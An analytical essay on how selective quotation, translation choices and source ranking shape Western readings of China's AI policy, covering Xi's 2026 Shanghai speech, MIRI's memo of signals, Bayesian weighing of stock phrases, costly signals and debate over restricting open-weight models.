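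More openly competitive commentary took the new organisation as its starting point. The Washington Examiner's *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own* treated its founding as one of the decisions that showed China was "determined to outcompete the United States". In September, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) opened by observing that China had put "World" in the organisation's name but left out the United States. Both articles argue from what China did, so comparing a quotation with the sentences around it can't settle whether they are right.

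Xi never said in the speech that China should lead the world in AI. Bloomberg reported his call for human control but summed up his vision by writing that Beijing "wants to lead" the next industrial revolution. That is a reasonable inference, since a government that sets up an international organisation in one of its own cities, trains other countries' officials and promotes its own open-source models is seeking leadership whether or not its president says so. But the word "vowing" presents this inference as something Xi said.

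### Cuts in the official summaries

Official summaries also cut the speech. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an English account released by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the day of the speech, includes both human control and the complaint but omits the closing sentence on loss of control. A foreign journalist who relied on it would not have known that Xi had used the term. The omissions do not seem to follow a consistent slant, because the ministry also left out the speech's other criticism of Washington, Xi's line that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

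Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) is shorter and changes the balance more. Its account of the point on risk omits early warning and emergency response, leaving a single sentence in which Xi, "stressing the need" for human control, urges everyone to oppose overstretching national security. This makes human control secondary to the objection about national security. An American who suspected that Chinese talk of safety was really about chip controls would find more support in Xinhua's summary than in the speech.

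| Version | Human control | "Overstretching" complaint | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ng and Chan (Associated Press) | No | Yes | No |
| Vaid (DW) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Semafor | No | No | No |
| Thome (Jamestown Foundation) | No | No | No |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xinhua | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these versions includes all three passages. Only MIRI's includes the line on loss of control, but it omits the complaint, so a reader would have had to find the full text to see both.

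### What the full English text changes

Even the full English text, which Xi's hosts released through Xinhua on the day of the speech, involves selection, because its translators had to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, which occurs nine times in the Chinese. Where Xi addresses the world, they always chose "security" or "secure". They used "safe" and "safety" only where he describes China's own policy, and they used "security" terms there too.

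The newsletter Sinocism published a different translation, which Anthropic's Claude produced and an editor revised. Near the start of the speech, Xi asks 安全如何保障, a question about *anquan* ("safety" or "security") when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation is "How to ensure security", while Sinocism's, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi 2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Both are correct, but they suggest different dangers to an English reader.

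The translation of *anquan* also affects how natural MIRI's cut looks. The word occurs five times in the point on risk, twice about AI and three times about countries. If a translator wrote "safety" for AI and "security" for countries, the paragraph would seem to change the subject halfway through, where MIRI stopped. In Chinese, Xi asks for more *anquan* and then objects to countries that stretch the idea too far. The official translators kept that continuity by using "secure" and "security" throughout.

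The official translators were less careful with the formula 坚持发展和安全并重. *Bingzhong* (并重) means to give two things equal weight, so Xi was saying that China has always treated development and *anquan* as equally important. The official English is that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This drops the equal weighting and makes development the context for safety rather than an aim of its own. An advocate of cooperation who quoted the English accurately would still overstate Xi's emphasis on safety. The next sentence of the full speech partly corrects this, as Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The Foreign Ministry's summary includes the sentence about emphasis but omits this comparison.

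The translators also toned down some of the ambition. Xi said that China was steadily contributing *Zhongguo fang'an* (中国方案), "Chinese solutions" or "Chinese proposals", a phrase that anyone looking for a bid for leadership would cite as evidence. In the English version, China is only "contributing steadily to the global AI governance". The "single country" that should not perform solo is *mouge guojia* (某个国家) in Chinese, which can also mean "a certain country", a common way of alluding to a country without naming it. This makes the Chinese phrase more pointed than the English one. The Associated Press and DW paraphrased Xi as saying that no single country should "dominate" AI or be allowed to, though he had used a musical metaphor and no word for domination.

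Foreign analysts sometimes make the speech sound more ambitious than the official translation does. Xi called *Zhongguo zhizao* (中国智造) a new hallmark of Chinese modernisation. The phrase is a pun on "made in China" that replaces the first character of "manufacture" with the one for "intelligence". The official translation is "Intelligent Manufacturing in China", which suggests smart factories. Kristy Loke translated it as "Chinese-made intelligence" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues 2026), an Asia Society essay collection, and took it to express an aim of exporting AI to the world. The preceding sentence in the speech is about smart devices in Chinese homes, which fits the official translation better. Loke favours selective coordination with China on AI risk, so a translation that makes China look more ambitious need not come from someone who wants a race.

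### What specialists found new

Specialists who read the whole speech concentrated on two expressions, one of which was *shikong*. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati noted that Xi had already raised an alarm in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Xi also sharpened his language on 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech, when he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

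The other expression was "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng*, 内生和衍生), whose prominent place Xiaomeng Lu noticed. Arcesati saw it as a possible sign that Xi was worried about design flaws in models, since an inherent risk comes from the technology itself rather than from criminal misuse. She connected it with a fear that AI systems might behave unpredictably.

Loke translated the same pair as "internal" and "external" to AI systems, and found that the first overlapped with Western concerns about control and misalignment and the second with concerns about misuse. "Internal" is close to the Chinese, but "external" is doubtful. *Yansheng* means "derived", as in a financial derivative, and describes a consequence of something else. Job losses would fit the word at least as well as terrorism. TC260's 2026 framework classes escape from human control as one of AI's wider effects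 on society. If Xi's speechwriters classed it the same way, loss of control would be a derived risk rather than an internal one, and Loke's match with the Western categories would fail.

Arcesati's caution about alignment rested partly on an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay's idea of human control was broader than stopping a superintelligent system from escaping, and included preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. A person who lets a chatbot make every decision has lost control in that sense, even if the chatbot does exactly what its makers intended. The journal published its warning about an "intelligence explosion" only in November, so readers in July had less reason to think that the leadership had extinction in mind.

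Lu attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models, an explanation that does not depend on what Xi privately fears. While those models were well behind, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem and regulate only how people used AI. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China's claim to leadership is more credible if its leaders address other countries' concerns. If Lu is right, the ambition emphasised in the race reading helps explain the safety language quoted in the cooperation reading, and an excerpt with only one of them hides the connection.

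Two contributors to the Asia Society collection attended the conference and came away with different impressions. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He found that companies mostly treated it as a compliance matter, and he expected proposals about loss of control to get little support. He thought China would be more receptive to joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

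Triolo's and Graylin's accounts partly cover different groups. Triolo based much of his optimism on research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models throughout their development, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. Graylin also acknowledged that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati was less sure, and suggested watching whether the speech produced more technical safety research or only tighter control of the industry.

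## Whose words are taken as China's

Few people doubt that Xi Jinping's speeches express the view of China's leadership, but much of the evidence for both readings comes from people whose standing is less clear, such as professors, company executives, military academics and committees of experts. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to ask first "who do you mean by China?" Qian's example is "Way to AGI", a Chinese online community that claims 8 million members. Only three of the 129 foreign sources on its reading list focus on AGI, and many of its guides are about making money from chatbots, so its size is weak evidence of a national drive for AGI.

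### How specialists rank Chinese sources

The traditional method is to ask which institution stands behind a statement. Michael Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, used it in 2012 to sort Chinese comments on President Obama's shift of attention towards Asia. His criteria came from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, who wrote that authority depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". Swaine had three groups:

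1. Authoritative sources explicitly speak for the regime. In descending order, they include statements by the government or the Party, statements by the foreign ministry, statements by its spokespeople, and its daily press briefings. Editorials in People's Daily and PLA Daily also belong here, because those newspapers represent the Party's Central Committee and the army.
2. Quasi-authoritative articles appear in People's Daily under pen names that sound like institutions. One is Zhong Sheng (钟声), which means the sound of a bell but can be heard as "voice of the centre".
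3. Non-authoritative sources include articles signed by individuals, even in the leading newspapers, and everything in Global Times, a commercial tabloid that People's Daily owns.

Swaine later decided that Zhong Sheng was at best a prominent member of the third group, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

Swaine found only a handful of comments in the first two groups and about a hundred in the third. The authoritative comments were restrained and sometimes conciliatory, while the lower-ranked ones were generally more critical of the United States. Journalists who quote whatever is available first can therefore make the government sound angrier than it is. In late 2016 the Guardian reported in a headline that Chinese "state media" had called for a plan to take Taiwan by force, based on a Global Times editorial. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of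 China’ through media reports* describes a similar case from 2012, when the harshest words about Hillary Clinton's visit to Beijing came from Global Times and the softer ones from a vice foreign minister.

In *Valedictory*, Miller defends reading controlled media for signs of what a government wants, a method analysts first developed to study Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But Miller points out that the number of Chinese newspapers rose from 188 in 1980 to 1,906 in 2015, and that some articles get little scrutiny beyond their writers' own caution. An analyst who ignores a source's rank can now find a Chinese quotation for almost any position.

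Swaine's scheme is about foreign policy commentary, so it has no place for technical standards or company announcements. His test can be extended to them by asking whom each source commits:

| Source | Whose view it expresses | Practical force on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders' speeches and central Party decisions | The leadership | Sets the direction for officials, who must turn it into rules |
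| Ministry and regulators' rules | The agency that issues them | Binding on companies |
| Standards bodies and expert committees | Officials and invited specialists | Usually advisory until a regulator relies on it |
| Editorials in Party and army newspapers | The institution that owns the newspaper | None directly, but officials take note |
| Signed articles in newspapers and military journals | The writer, within limits the editors accept | None |
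| State-linked scholars | The scholar | None, except through advice |
| Companies and their executives | The company | Only over its own products |

A senior leader's statement can have less practical force than a regulator's rules. Xi's call for human control of AI gives companies no specific instructions, whereas the internet regulator's rules for chatbots determine whether a company may sell a product.

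### MIRI's thirteen signals

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* is the most convenient test on the cooperation side, because it lists its evidence one item at a time. The October 2026 version has thirteen entries:

| Speaker | Entries | Strongest wording about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, the premier and a vice premier | 4 | "loss of control" |
| Foreign ministry and the ambassador to the United Nations | 2 | "risks beyond human control" |
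| TC260, the standards body | 1 | Progress that may "exceed human anticipation and control" |
| Joint declaration with other countries | 1 | "Many risks", with no mention of catastrophe |
| Scholars and their association | 5 | "extinction of humankind" |

Eight of the thirteen entries come from the Chinese state or from a text it signed, but all the language about extinction, existential risk and threats to human survival is in the other five. Yi Zeng, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of those five. The others MIRI quotes are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University.

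An official and a scholar from China both spoke at the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023. The ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press the stop button. Zeng, the scholar, told the council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zhang's statement is good evidence that the government was willing to talk publicly about losing control of AI, but Zeng's doesn't show that the government fears extinction.

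The gap has narrowed since MIRI updated the memo. The Party's theory journal, which carries more weight than a professor's interview, has now also published an article warning of a threat to human survival. Under Swaine's test, it still matters who signed the article.

MIRI is open about its selection. The title refers to promising signals, the introduction refers to statements by the government "and prominent figures", and each entry names the speaker and usually gives their position, so anyone can do the count above in a few minutes. But MIRI attributes the willingness to engage to "China" in its opening sentence, and in the next it attributes a single "desire to coordinate" to both the officials and the scholars. A congressional aide who copies the line about extinction into a briefing and attributes it to "China" presents Zeng's view as the Chinese government's.

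MIRI also makes one of the scholars' bodies sound more official than it was at first. The memo calls the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) "China's own AI safety institute". When CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described a loose network with no secretariat, and suggested that the government might not have decided on its approach. MIRI's own source for the association's leadership, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), credits the thinkers in its title, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*.

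In some respects the evidence for the memo's case is stronger than the memo shows. It omits the Central Committee's decision of July 2024 to establish a supervision system for AI *anquan*, which outranks most of the entries and was addressed to Chinese officials. Seven of the eight official entries come from diplomatic texts or speeches at international events. The exception is the TC260 framework, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that its previous version was written mainly for domestic readers. They noted that TC260 released it during China's national cybersecurity week, while Beijing used the UN meetings a week later to promote something else.

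MIRI did not add the TC260 entry to its memo until October. In the July version, which had twelve entries, MIRI introduced Xi's quotation by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control". It has since removed that description. Both changes brought the memo closer to what Chinese institutions had written.

### What scholars' words are worth

There is still a good argument for quoting scholars. Senior scientists and academics often have more say in policy in China than in the United States, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. They fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less inclined to join public debate and less able to shape it. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, trained many of the people who now run Chinese AI start-ups. Xue chaired the committee that advises the science ministry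 on AI governance.

In September 2021 Xue's committee issued ethical norms, one of which was that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan thought this notable but pointed out that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and might not represent the leadership. Two years later Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which used almost the same words. It would have been premature to call the norms "China's position" in 2021, but an analyst who ignored them because of their low rank would have missed where policy was going.

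One success doesn't show how often this happens. To forecast policy from what scholars say, an analyst would also have to count the advisory committee proposals that the leadership never took up. Scholars also disagree with each other. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao argued for urgently shifting research towards safety, while Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, described AGI as a distant possibility.

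MIRI's memo doesn't mention Gao, which is odd, because few Chinese scientists have had better access to the leadership. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on AGI arguing that an intelligence explosion without sufficient countermeasures would "inevitably be catastrophic". He also wrote the 2025 People's Daily article that ChinaTalk's Believer used as evidence of a race. Either side could quote Gao as the scientist the Party listens to. But both pieces are signed, so on Swaine's ranking neither counts as a statement of the Party's position.

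### An Alibaba executive and the party-state

The race reading depends on lower-ranked speakers too. In its 2025 paper on AGI, the Jamestown Foundation quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that AGI is a certainty and that artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal. It then says that such pronouncements and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model "highlight" that the party-state "now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", which treats what companies say and do as evidence of the government's view.

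The Jamestown author has a reason for treating the two together. Under what officials call the new national system (*xinxing juguo tizhi*, 新型举国体制), the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies to put breakthroughs to use. Companies listen closely to officials. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing in DigiChina's forum, described leaders' speeches at the 2026 Shanghai conference as guidance that companies would interpret and might benefit from following. If Wu was repeating what he heard from Beijing, his words are indirect evidence of what Beijing wants.

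However, neither superintelligence nor AGI appeared in Xi's April speech to the Politburo or in the "AI+" plan, which came out a month before Wu spoke. Wu had customers and investors to impress, and he was presenting Alibaba's model as an "Android for the AI era". Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI". That is somewhat too categorical, since the Five-Year Plan mentions exploring AGI, but it is a fair warning against inferring national policy from a company's ambitions. Sheehan's point about executives also weakens the Jamestown inference more than it weakens MIRI's use of professors.

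Alibaba had also signed the December 2024 safety pledge. A writer who takes Wu's speech as the party-state's position has no obvious reason to dismiss the pledge as corporate talk, and an advocate of cooperation who takes the pledge as the party-state's position has no obvious reason to dismiss the speech.

Company statements are better evidence about companies than about the government, but companies build the systems. If Wu means it, Alibaba will try to build superintelligence whether or not the State Council has a policy on it, and an American official would want to know that. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, has said publicly that he would build AGI by giving a model a body and letting it learn from what happens. He also signed a joint statement with Chinese and foreign scientists in March 2024 on red lines that AI developers should not cross.

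Companies' statements are an imperfect guide even to their own conduct. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven. When CnAISDA reissued the Chinese pledge in July 2025, DeepSeek did not sign again.

### Two professors in PLA Daily

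On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. The argument over *tongyong rengong zhineng* hardly arises here, because Rong and Hu mostly use the English letters "AGI" and an editor's note defines the term as human-level intelligence.

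Advocates of an AI race and advocates of US–China safety cooperation can both find support in Rong and Hu's text, which is now available in English. Rong and Hu write that the military must treat AGI as a priority in future operations and prepare for an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". They also warn that AGI could favour the attacker so heavily that striking first becomes the best defence, which would make war more likely. They doubt that people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must stay under human control.

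On Swaine's ranking, an editorial in PLA Daily would be authoritative, but this was a signed article on page seven, in a section for debate, and Hu's rank doesn't make it authoritative. It shows that two well-placed military academics were thinking about AGI in the American sense by January 2025, and that the army's editors were content for officers to read their views. It does not show that the army has a doctrine, budget or programme for AGI. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative pieces give insight into "the bounds of acceptable policy debate", and this article deserves about that much weight. Over the following year, Chinese military writing mostly turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models, with no visible follow-up to the article.

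The best defence of such sources is that there may be nothing better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that China was not racing, acknowledged that he could not see into its defence sector. Miller describes a large system of restricted publications in which Chinese officials have traditionally written more frankly than in public, so an article that foreigners can read is probably more cautious than the internal discussion. An analyst who used only the boldest article would also miss that military thinking can be less confident than outsiders expect. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the army's decision-makers were starting to recognise that AI would be hard to integrate and might create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

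### American voices in Chinese media

Chinese readers have the same difficulty with the United States. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. About 85% reported the essays neutrally, many of them with sympathy, but only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays.

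The cuts were sharpest for "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports chip controls and describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a grave threat. Only 18% of the Chinese sources on it mentioned the rivalry. A financial news site translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the CCP, and a recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The researcher thought writers and editors had probably made these choices themselves, partly from caution and partly because their readers cared more about the technology. State media took little notice of the essays. A Chinese reader could see Amodei as a worried scientist without learning that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

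Other Chinese writers choose a harsher American to represent the United States. In 2025 the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a magazine influential among Chinese intellectuals, contrasted DeepSeek's open models with an American path set by "runaway tech capital". They named the investor Peter Thiel as the representative of that path. Jeffrey Ding, who published a translation in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, thought some of the comparisons "overly crude".

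In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with Zeng and Xue. MIRI added the two professors' remarks to its list of signals from China. AI Frontiers reported that a widely reposted Chinese commentary on the event stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for an international treaty. Like Zeng and Xue in China, Sanders was not in a position to set his country's AI policy.

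## What a quoted passage can show about intentions

An accurate quotation from Xi Jinping or the State Council may reveal little about what they intend, even though they set China's AI policy. How much it reveals depends on how the writer found the passage and on whether a government with different intentions would have used the same words.

### The chance of finding a usable line

Suppose that a Chinese plan has 200 paragraphs and that each has a 3% chance of containing a sentence that suits the race reading. (All the probabilities in this section are illustrative.) The chance that no paragraph contains one is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a writer who searches the whole plan has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one usable line. An advocate of cooperation has the same chance if each paragraph is also 3% likely to contain a sentence that suits the cooperation reading.

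If the plan were half as ambitious, so that the 3% became 1.5%, the writer would still find a suitable line about 95% of the time. A single quotation is therefore weak evidence of how ambitious the plan is. Counting the suitable lines is more informative, because the more ambitious plan would have about six and the other about three. For the same reason, the share of the 2017 plan devoted to research and industry is better evidence of its drafters' priorities than any one sentence about "commanding heights".

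The calculation assumes that the paragraphs are independent, but in real documents they aren't. Drafters tend to put military matters in one section and ethics in another, which makes it more likely that a document has no suitable line. However, a writer who finds nothing in one document can try the next, and China publishes many plans, standards and speeches.

### How far a phrase or an act should move a belief

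Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Chinese leaders are really concerned about losing control of AI, and a 70% chance that they mention safety out of routine. The reader then finds the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in a new speech. Concerned leaders would have a 95% chance of using the phrase, and leaders following routine a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the reader multiplies the original odds of 30 to 70 by this ratio, which raises the estimated chance that the leaders are really concerned from 30% to 31%.

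An act can be much stronger evidence of intentions than a quoted passage. Suppose a Chinese regulator holds back a leading company's best model until it passes tests for loss of control. If concerned leaders would allow this with a probability of 0.5 and unconcerned leaders with a probability of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 5.

| Evidence | Probability if concerned | Probability if routine | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 30%) |
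|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase present | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| Stock phrase missing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Model held back for tests | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 68% |

Specialists look for changes in stock phrases because, as the second row shows, the absence of the phrase is stronger evidence than its presence. If the phrase appeared in ten speeches and each were separate evidence, the belief would rise to 42%. But speechwriters copy earlier speeches, so ten uses are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

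Readers who reason correctly from the same evidence can still disagree if they started with different estimates. The regulator's act would raise one reader's estimate from 10% to 36% and another's from 60% to 88%.

### What would be expensive to fake

The regulator's act is strong evidence because a government that didn't care about the danger would have little reason to bear the cost. Political scientists call this a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands, for instance with a public promise that their own citizens will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.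 Fearon acknowledged that real leaders don't always behave as the model predicts.

CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied the idea of costly signals to AI and used two further categories. The sender bears instalment costs over time, as with continuing checks on AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres. The sender bears reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret. CSET counts public statements about AI policy as a way of tying hands.

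Xi's July speech fits that description only weakly. The costs in Fearon's model come from domestic audiences, and a leader who controls the press and faces no election has less to fear from them. Xi could lose some standing abroad if China ignored its own warnings about loss of control. But he promised no particular test or limit, so foreigners would struggle to show that he had broken his word.

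China's chatbot rules cost companies more than its advisory frameworks do, because companies must pay to comply before they can sell anything. This expense is good evidence that officials care about the content chatbots give the public, but poor evidence that they fear losing control of AI, since a cost can show that a concern is sincere without showing what the concern is. The advisory frameworks do list the dangers of losing control, but companies can ignore the frameworks at little expense.

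A binding rule that delayed valuable models because of the dangers described in those frameworks would be better evidence for the cooperation reading. So would a decision to reserve scarce computing power for safety tests. According to Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers told Graylin in Shanghai that American chip restrictions left them with fewer resources for testing. Setting chips aside for tests would therefore be a sacrifice. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in Chinese data centres would be a greater one, because it would show a rival how much computing power China has.

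The race reading should meet the same standard. Kyle Chan found none of his three signs of a sprint to AGI, each of which would have required Beijing to sacrifice its chip-makers' sales, its companies' independence or the foreign popularity of their models. There is better evidence of military interest in AI generally. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese armed forces, most of them private companies founded after 2010 rather than state-owned arms makers. Buying from that many companies shows that the military wants to use AI, whatever its professors write, but not that it wants AGI.

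Even if a government makes a large sacrifice to signal its intentions, the signal may not remain reliable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, and found two difficulties that apply equally to China. A sacrifice that looks large today may be small compared with what a government could gain once it has such a system. Leaders also change, and the same leaders may want different things when they have more power. A Chinese act of restraint in 2026 would therefore be better evidence about policy in 2027 than about what China would do with a decisive lead.

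### The argument over open models

Chinese companies are known for releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, alter and run. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had held closed-door meetings with AI companies about restricting foreign access to their most capable models. Such restrictions could be a costly signal. According to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, Reuters described the leadership as treating advanced AI as a "critical national asset". Graylin, citing Reuters and the Financial Times, added that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on both advanced models and semiconductor technology.

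Other evidence pointed towards continued openness. On 16 July the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that replaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day Xi endorsed "open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*, 开源开放). Some newspapers took this as a promise to keep releasing models. The Strategist pointed out that the slogan dates from 2017 and covers software, data and research as well as models, and that Xinhua had applied it to chip designs in March. Xi could therefore keep his word even if companies withheld their best systems.

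Company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin offered three explanations: officials had not yet told them about the planned restriction, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction was narrower than a general ban.

If Beijing did restrict its best models, advocates of cooperation could present the decision as proof that it feared misuse. Advocates of a race could present it as proof that China was guarding a strategic weapon. Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, thought it unclear whether the discussion reflected worry about how models behave or about technology and know-how leaking abroad. A restriction would be likely under either motive, so on its own it would not help an analyst decide between them. The details of the rule would be more useful:

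| Detail of the rule | More likely if officials fear misuse | More likely if officials fear leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Anyone who could download the model, including in China | Foreigners |
| Use through the company's own servers | Allowed, since the company can refuse dangerous requests | Limited for foreigners, who could learn from the answers |
| Models covered | Those that fail tests for cyber or biological dangers | The most advanced, whatever the test results |
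| Accompanying measures | Stronger safeguards and cleaner training data | Controls on chip technology |

The July reports fit the right-hand column somewhat better, because they mentioned foreign access, the most capable models and semiconductors. They don't rule out fear of misuse, since officials might worry about foreign hackers using a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks. Officials may have both motives. In May 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily that open and closed models were the industry's "two legs", which together would help the industry develop and protect national security.

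Commercial motives also make intentions harder to infer. Alibaba kept its strongest models closed for part of 2026, then announced on 19 July that the next one would be open. The Strategist called Xi's speech the likely reason for the change. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, Webster (2026) wrote that Alibaba had probably closed the earlier models to win cloud customers. He noted that when Alibaba returned to open releases, it also sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models.

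### What the expected crackdown reveals about the observer

Graham Webster, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, asked why the crackdown that many foreigners expected had not happened by August. One of the four possible triggers he examined was that dissidents might use open models against the Party. He thought this was unlikely to lead to a ban, because officials already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. Cyberattacks were a more plausible trigger. A joint American and British assessment had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. But China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, and a new model adds less to the threat if its users lack expertise and computing power.

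A demonstration that AI could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm Beijing, but officials could respond with safeguards or limits on training data instead of a ban. Webster also considered unexpected dangers such as loss of control. Chinese experts had told him that American companies, whose models were thought to be about six months ahead, would probably encounter these first. Chinese officials could then watch what happened and block later releases if necessary.

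If the last explanation is right, Chinese leaders could fear loss of control and still not restrict open models yet, because they expected a warning from California. Sceptics might argue that leaders who were really afraid would have acted already, but the lack of a ban is only weak evidence against urgent concern.

Webster then asked why observers, himself included, found the lack of a crackdown puzzling. He reasoned that they must already have a theory that predicts one, perhaps that Chinese leaders are coming to think like cautious AI safety researchers. This reminded him of American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, a habit that a former professor of his had compared to waiting for Godot. He suggested studying "how Chinese politics is, rather than how it isn't".

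His point also applies to observers who see hostility in whatever China does. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes and opposes a view among American policymakers that open models are a cheap way for adversaries to advance. Someone who held that view and would also treat a ban on exporting models as preparation for conflict would learn nothing about China's intentions from whether it released models openly or banned their export.

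### How prior beliefs shape readings of an adversary

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI was an issue. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous. He thought this was sometimes rational. A scientist who gave up a well-supported theory at every odd result would make no progress, and someone with good reason to think a state is aggressive should be suspicious of its offers. Jervis noted that Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous German act into his own theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, so greater open-mindedness does not explain why Churchill was right about Hitler.

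Jervis also suggested that people can explain away contradictory evidence more easily when it arrives in small pieces. An American who reads one Chinese statement on AI safety a month can dismiss each one as routine. A compilation such as MIRI's presents the contradictory evidence all at once, which makes it harder to ignore but also gives the compiler's choices more influence.

Jervis also warned that people who suddenly discover an important interest in common with another state tend to overestimate how much they share. Advocates of cooperation risk this mistake when they move from "some of the same risks" to "the same risks". He also distrusted sets of beliefs that all support one policy but have no logical connection to each other. Someone who thinks that China is racing, that AGI is near and that chip controls work should ask why all three beliefs support the same policy, and so should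 someone who rejects all three.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to test three theories of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions. In the first, observers respond to costly behaviour, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, and in the second, to changes in military strength. Yarhi-Milo's own theory, "selective attention", predicts that leaders notice evidence that fits their expectations or is vivid, especially impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

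Her first case was the administration of President Jimmy Carter. When the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw a larger design, but Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw opportunism. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June and believed they had reached an understanding, so he felt betrayed as well as alarmed. Vance called the invasion an "aberration" and kept his earlier view.

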